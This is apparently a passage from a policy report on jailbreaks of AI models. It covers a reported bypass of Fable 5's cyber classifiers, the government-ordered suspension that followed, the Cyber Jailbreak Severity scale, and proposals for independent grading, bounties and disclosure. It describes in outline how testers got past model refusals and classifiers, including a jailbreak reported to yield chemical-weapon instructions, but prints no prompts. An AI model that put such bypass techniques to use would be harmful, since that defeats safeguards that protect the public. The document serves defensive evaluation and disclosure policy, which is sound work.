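That figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it, and Anthropic gives no success rate for versions adapted to the new classifier. Anthropic does report that researchers from the US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this assessment is hard to compare with other results because it includes no numbers.

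### Was the bypass dangerous?

The government treated the bypass as a security risk. CNAS writes that officials had heard of jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies, and that the government issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details and that it had received only verbal evidence.

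The case for caution was reasonable. Anthropic said the underlying model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If researchers could get past the filters within days, officials could not know which capabilities the next attempt would expose.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. The company later ran the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

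The result for Opus 4.8 is the most informative because that model answers when Fable 5's filters block a request. Even if the filters had worked perfectly, Amazon's researchers could probably have got the same help from Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already reported in the system card that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because the filters, as intended, kept sending the work to Opus 4.8.

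But Anthropic's comparison shows only what the technique produced when Amazon used it. Trying a technique on code with simple flaws will turn up simple flaws. Testers would have to try it on code whose flaws weaker models can't find to learn whether it also gave access to the model's rarer abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the published comparison covers only the examples in Amazon's report. CNAS recommends that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models before deciding how to respond.

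Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. This is hard to dispute, since the UK AI Security Institute's experts have broken every system they tested. But the argument leaves open how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and in June there was no agreed threshold.

### What "no universal jailbreak" left out

Testers can truthfully report that they found no universal jailbreak even if they found dozens of narrow ones. Under FAR.AI's threshold, even an attack that works on 53 of 72 requests doesn't count as universal. Readers also can't tell how much of their time testers spent looking for narrow jailbreaks, or whether they recorded the ones they came across.

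Anthropic had made a similar claim before. According to CNAS, the company announced in January 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak for its safeguards. Testers had still found narrower jailbreaks.

Anthropic warned that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. The Fable 5 card went further and reported, according to CNAS, that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Few people who saw only the headline claim would have expected that. Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably worked on too few kinds of request to meet its definition. Reporting how many kinds it worked on would have been more useful than saying only that it wasn't universal.

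Days after launch, a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it wasn't a jailbreak of the safety systems. The researcher had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, but the strongest protections are separate classifiers. The distinction is sound, so a report should give separate results for getting past the model's refusals and getting past the classifiers.

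After restoring access, Anthropic published a list of cyber uses in four categories. A launch report could have used the same list, with the additions in the last column.

| Kind of request | Intended treatment | What a launch report could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, such as developing ransomware | Block all | Every jailbreak found, narrow or universal, and the hours spent looking |
| High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors | The same, plus whether weaker models give the same help |
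| Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution | How often requests get through, and why this isn't necessarily a failure |
| Benign, such as fixing known flaws | Allow | How often the filters block these requests by mistake |

Anthropic calls the extra blocking in the lower two rows a "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report belong in the third row. The exploit demonstration is harder to place because exploit development is in the second row, where Anthropic wants to block everything, yet much weaker models could write this particular exploit.

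With such a table, officials who thought Fable 5 should never help find software flaws could have objected to the policy itself. The table might not have prevented the recall, though. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test the safeguards before launch, so officials may already have known more than the public did.

The table would also have shown that the boundary between low-risk and high-risk results is hard to apply. Under Anthropic's list, a code review is low-risk if it finds a simple flaw and high-risk if it finds one that no other model could have found, even when the requests are of the same kind. A tester may not know which kind of result a request will produce until the model has answered. The boundary also moves whenever another developer releases a better model.

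Anthropic has since changed its rules, and says in the Fable 5.1 card that the newer model allows vulnerability discovery in source code. Testers could therefore record the same request and answer as a bypass of Fable 5 but as ordinary use of Fable 5.1, so a report has to give the version of the rules the testers used.

### How Anthropic's scale grades a jailbreak

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes.

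| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It significantly speeds up even experts, and misuse would have severe consequences | Existing tools or weaker models give the same help |
| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works almost at once, with little skill in using language models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
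| Discoverability | It is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

The scores add up to one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Otherwise, scorers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, because the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or because no quick fix exists.

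Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, capability gain would be well above zero, so scorers would go on to score the other three axes and add up the total. A technique that worked only on this flaw would score zero for breadth, which could make the total misleadingly low. Scorers could then raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely deployed software as one reason to do so.

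If someone uses a jailbreak to get a present-day model to find Log4Shell, the capability gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the attacker's alternatives have changed. A severity level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

Going by Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the zero rule would probably put that bypass at CJS-0 too. That score makes sense if the technique could never do more than it did in the report. But scorers who judge a jailbreak only by the first outputs someone got can give zero to a technique that would work just as well on much harder problems. They need to try the technique on the most dangerous tasks the model can do before applying the rule.

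Under the zero rule, a jailbreak of a well-protected model is also rated less severe if another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, because attackers can use that model instead. The lower rating accurately reflects how much the jailbreak adds to the danger, but it would be a poor reason for the better-protected developer to relax its safeguards.

### Who should write the scale and apply it?

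Software security already has a standard of this kind, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Security teams developed both because a severity score alone doesn't provide this information.

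In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Meta as well as companies that worked on that draft, so its proposal could give more developers a common vocabulary, though the scale was written by the companies whose products it would grade.

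Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's draft but object to developers grading the severity of jailbreaks of their own models. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to underrate successful attacks. Most also keep their grading rules private, and a finding that one company rates as most severe may barely interest another.

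The floor rule only partly resolves this objection. It stops a developer from overruling the calculated level, but the developer can still choose low scores on the four axes, and scoring capability gain in particular takes a lot of judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer that overrode the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in published statistics.

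CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency assess severity, on a different set of axes:

- Universality is the range of requests the jailbreak works on.
- Depth is whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task.
- Unlocks are how dangerous the resulting help is.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, which matters for cases like the UK institute's jailbreak. That jailbreak started with single-turn conversations and within days worked on agent tasks, where the model can carry out an attack instead of just describing it.

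Government assessors wouldn't have a commercial reason to understate a jailbreak, but they may have other interests. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk not long before the recall, and senior officials had clashed publicly with the company's leaders. Without a published method and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell a technical judgement from a political one. An independent body would be less influenced by commercial and political interests, but it would need access to the models and to experts in each kind of harm.

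### Why severity can't stand in for coverage

A severity level describes a jailbreak that somebody has found. It doesn't measure coverage, which is the range of attacks that testers tried. Suppose one developer tests its model against ten classes of attack and finds a high-severity jailbreak in one. A second developer tests only two of those classes and finds nothing worse than a low-severity jailbreak. A customer who compares the worst severity level found for each model will choose the second, although nobody has tried the other eight classes on it.

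Judging developers this way would also penalize them for testing carefully, since more testing can raise the worst level found but never lower it. A report should therefore include the levels in its coverage table, so that an empty cell means "not tested" rather than "none found".

Several minor jailbreaks can also add up to a serious one. An attack on a company's network might require getting in, gaining extra permissions and moving to other machines. Three narrow jailbreaks, one for each step, could each receive a low level but together support the whole operation. Anthropic lets scorers raise the level when findings combine, but someone has to notice the combination first. Combinations are much easier to notice in a table that sorts jailbreaks by the step they help with.

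The CJS scale also covers only cybersecurity. A jailbreak for biological weapons has no level on it at all, however dangerous the answers are.

### Evidence that arrives after release

No team can try every narrow jailbreak before launch, and the public starts attempting jailbreaks on the first day. Bounties and disclosure channels let developers learn from those attempts. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks.

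Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms, which let anyone submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Its main limits are that it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and doesn't pay.

If nobody submits a jailbreak, that is weak evidence of security, because nobody knows how many people looked for one. The lack of payment makes the absence of submissions even harder to interpret. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, Anthropic itself has written that without well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic can catch some unreported attacks by monitoring stored conversations.

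Other kinds of jailbreak are harder to report. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on rules they can't see. The agreements still cover a jailbreak after the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

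Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found no way to describe the technique behind a harmful answer. Google would still benefit from knowing which attacks work, even if fixes take that long.

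The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its member developers have exchanged information with one another under an agreement that covers jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities. Customers can't use that information to judge testing coverage, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to at least publish how much its members share.

Their larger proposal is a clearinghouse that would take jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one set of rules, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited period while developers fixed the problem, then publish under their own names and receive a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. If it broke those figures down by attack class, readers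 could compare them with the developer's coverage table and see which classes the testers had missed.

Software security has had a body like this, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. Developers don't have to respond to the reports.
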